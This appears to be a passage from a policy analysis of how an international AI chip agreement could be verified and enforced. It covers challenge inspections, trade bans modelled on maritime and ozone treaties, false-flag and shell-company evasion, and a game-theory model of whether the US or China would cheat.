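A majority of the treaty's council could order a challenge inspection, which would require a government to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Moving 10,000 chips past them would be very difficult, because the chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, but erasing the records of what the chips had done would be much easier.

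The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council votes to change the limit. That is enough to follow up good tips, but not to check every small building with suspicious cooling equipment. At that rate, inspecting 1,000 candidate buildings would take 50 years. A method for detecting small sites is therefore of little practical use unless it produces few false alarms, however many real sites it finds.

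Governments could also report chips lost, keep running them in secret and plausibly deny it. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Refusing permits to every chip reported lost would make those chips useless to whoever held them, whether or not the loss was real, as long as nobody had defeated the permit system. For older chips without that system, one option is a short amnesty in which owners who declare a forgotten or hidden cluster pay a fine, while owners whom inspectors catch later lose the hardware.

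### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years. An agreement with milder aims has the same weakness if chip owners can avoid the cost of complying by moving them to a country that hasn't joined.

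#### The shipping rule

Shipping treaties deal with states outside the agreement through a rule of "no more favourable treatment". MARPOL members must also apply the convention's requirements to ships from non-member states in their ports, so an owner can't avoid them by registering a tanker in a country that never ratified. The rule works without the flag state's consent because the ship has to come to port.

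A chip in a non-member's data centre need never enter a member country, but members could still apply the rule to whatever crosses their borders, such as new chips, second-hand servers and cloud services. Trager and colleagues would go further and let certified countries ban imports of any goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified country. They would also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an outsider could lose its own access to the market. Such a ban would be easier to apply to AI services than to goods, because a customs officer could hardly tell whether an engineer had designed a car part with help from an unlicensed model.

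#### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

UNEP's *Article 4* sets out more developed restrictions. Members had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and consider banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. They had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies, loans or insurance for exporting plants to make them. For chips, the equivalent steps would cover accelerators, then servers, then AI services, and would restrict factory equipment separately.

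The protocol also lets members trade normally with a non-member that follows the rules and submits data to prove it. A chip agreement would almost certainly need the same exception for Taiwan, because China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a separate member state. Read literally, the draft treaty's ban on equipment sales to non-members could block sales to the TSMC factories that most of its members depend on.

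Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its trade bans probably helped, although their effect is hard to separate from that of substitutes for the chemicals and aid to poorer countries. The treaty also had broad coverage from the start, because it couldn't take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

#### Chip bans against a state with its own factories

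The draft treaty follows a similar pattern. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved. Sales of chip-making equipment would depend on the risk of the buyer diverting it or leaving the treaty. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused, and even other advanced chips, such as those for phones, would need authorisation.

The ban would work, but slowly, against a country that imports all its chips. If such a country already had 100,000 H100s when the ban began, it couldn't easily replace them, but most would keep running for several years, and they could reach any of the proposed training limits within four months. Members would have to offer the country something in exchange for access to those chips, or accept the risk until the chips wore out.

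The ban by itself would probably fail against China, because Huawei's chip output for 2026 alone would be enough to exceed any of the proposed training limits. Restrictions on equipment and memory could still slow the growth of that output.

A share of the world total is a poor test for when a chip agreement can start. Under the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds test, the United States could almost start one by itself, since 72% of capacity added since 2022 has ended up there. A country that keeps using a banned chemical damages the ozone layer in proportion to the amount it uses, but a small share of the world's AI chips can be enough for one forbidden training run.

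Shared export controls can also fail if a country stops applying them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that it seems difficult to prevent a country from agreeing to such controls and later breaking the agreement. An exporter that left could sell to every state the others had refused.

The draft treaty's last resort is "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. States would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The threat of such actions might be credible against a small country or a private group. But using them against a nuclear-armed state with dozens of data centres and its own chip factories could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

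#### How false flags get around the rules

Even owners in member states may falsely claim to be somewhere else. IMO counted 529 ships flying false flags in the year to April 2026, and nearly 40 countries reported misuse of their flags, according to Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* (2026). A ship flies a false flag when the country named on its papers hasn't registered it, so no government is really responsible for its condition. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* adds that 356 of the ships had no classification society to survey them either.

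IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* describes ships that keep using a flag after their registration has ended, fraudulent companies that set up convincing websites and pose as a country's official registry, and crews that broadcast another ship's identity over the radio system ships use to report their positions. IMO can publish the names of offending ships, but no binding international rules govern registration, and the guidelines it approved in April 2026 are not binding either.

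Sanctions seem to have created much of the demand for false flags. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026) cites data from the tracking firm Windward, which found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, 88% of them linked to Western sanctions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* (2026) describes false flags as a recent addition to the methods used to sell Russian oil. A rule of no more favourable treatment can't stop these ships if they sail only to ports that accept them.

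A trade ban on chips would create demand for false identities. A cloud company in a banned country could falsely claim to hold a licence from a member state, or rent a shell company that has one. Digital signatures make a false claim much harder, because a seller can check a licence against the issuing government's public key in seconds. They don't stop a company from renting a licensed shell company, or a real regulator from selling licences to anyone who pays. Other members would have to audit the regulators and be willing to stop recognising their licences.

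#### Reasons to join

States would have reasons to join besides threats. Belfield argues that states would want to prevent unsafe AI development elsewhere, and that states with strict rules at home wouldn't want foreign competitors to undercut them. Once the main suppliers had joined, others would join to keep buying chips. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Trager and colleagues add shared access to safe AI technology, which would matter most to countries without developers of their own.

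Belfield models his chip agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he accepts that critics could complain that both let a few countries keep a powerful technology and decide who else may have it. Supplying chips on fair terms would answer part of this complaint, but if suppliers can withdraw access at will, smaller countries may have a reason to look for other suppliers.

### Would the United States and China both accept enforcement?

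The sharpest disagreement is about whether to start without China. Belfield thinks his chip agreement needs only a small group of countries to take part actively, because so few make advanced chips, though he lists tension with China among its risks. Scher and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential, and acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. If the aim is a worldwide limit on training, the size of Huawei's output supports Scher and colleagues' view. A smaller group could still set standards for the chips it sells.

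Sceptics argue that even if both countries signed, each would be too tempted to cheat and win the race. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model. Each side gives a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 1.5 to winning the race. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, and an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If one side breaks the agreement first, its expected value is

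1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning.

This is more than 1 only if that chance is above about 74%. The two sides start level in this example, so the first to cheat would need a long head start before the other noticed. Quick detection can prevent such a head start, so hidden data centres matter a lot to whether an agreement would last.

The result depends heavily on the values assumed. If winning is worth 2, cheating becomes worthwhile at a 56% chance of success. Aarne and Petrie concede that losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold in the original example falls from 74% to about 68%. The 10% risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, but the relevant beliefs are those of the two governments, which may be quite different. The model also suggests that a clear leader would be hard to recruit. A country that put its chance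 of winning at 80% would stay out unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or the other side offered concessions.

No published agreement commits the United States or China to inspections of this kind, so their demands have to be inferred from their positions. The United States would need to see production records from Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, and would want quick access to suspected sites, including government ones. China would need proof that Washington couldn't use the firmware in American chips to shut down Chinese data centres. It would also need the same right to inspect sites in Tennessee that American inspectors had in China.

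Technical measures could address some of these problems. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be of little use unless the other was also compromised. They assume this might raise the cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Each side could also build the tamper-proof casings for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to build them well.

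It is harder to settle what happens to the American lead. Aarne and Petrie expect the country that is behind to want a guarantee that the balance of power won't shift, for example through shared technology or a veto on new training runs. The leader would much prefer to promise only that it won't use AI to threaten others, such as by undermining their nuclear deterrents, so that it could keep developing AI. But inspectors would find that promise extremely difficult to verify, because it covers weapons nobody has invented yet. By the time one appeared, the weaker country might have lost the leverage to object, so it has good reason to demand the stronger guarantee at the start.
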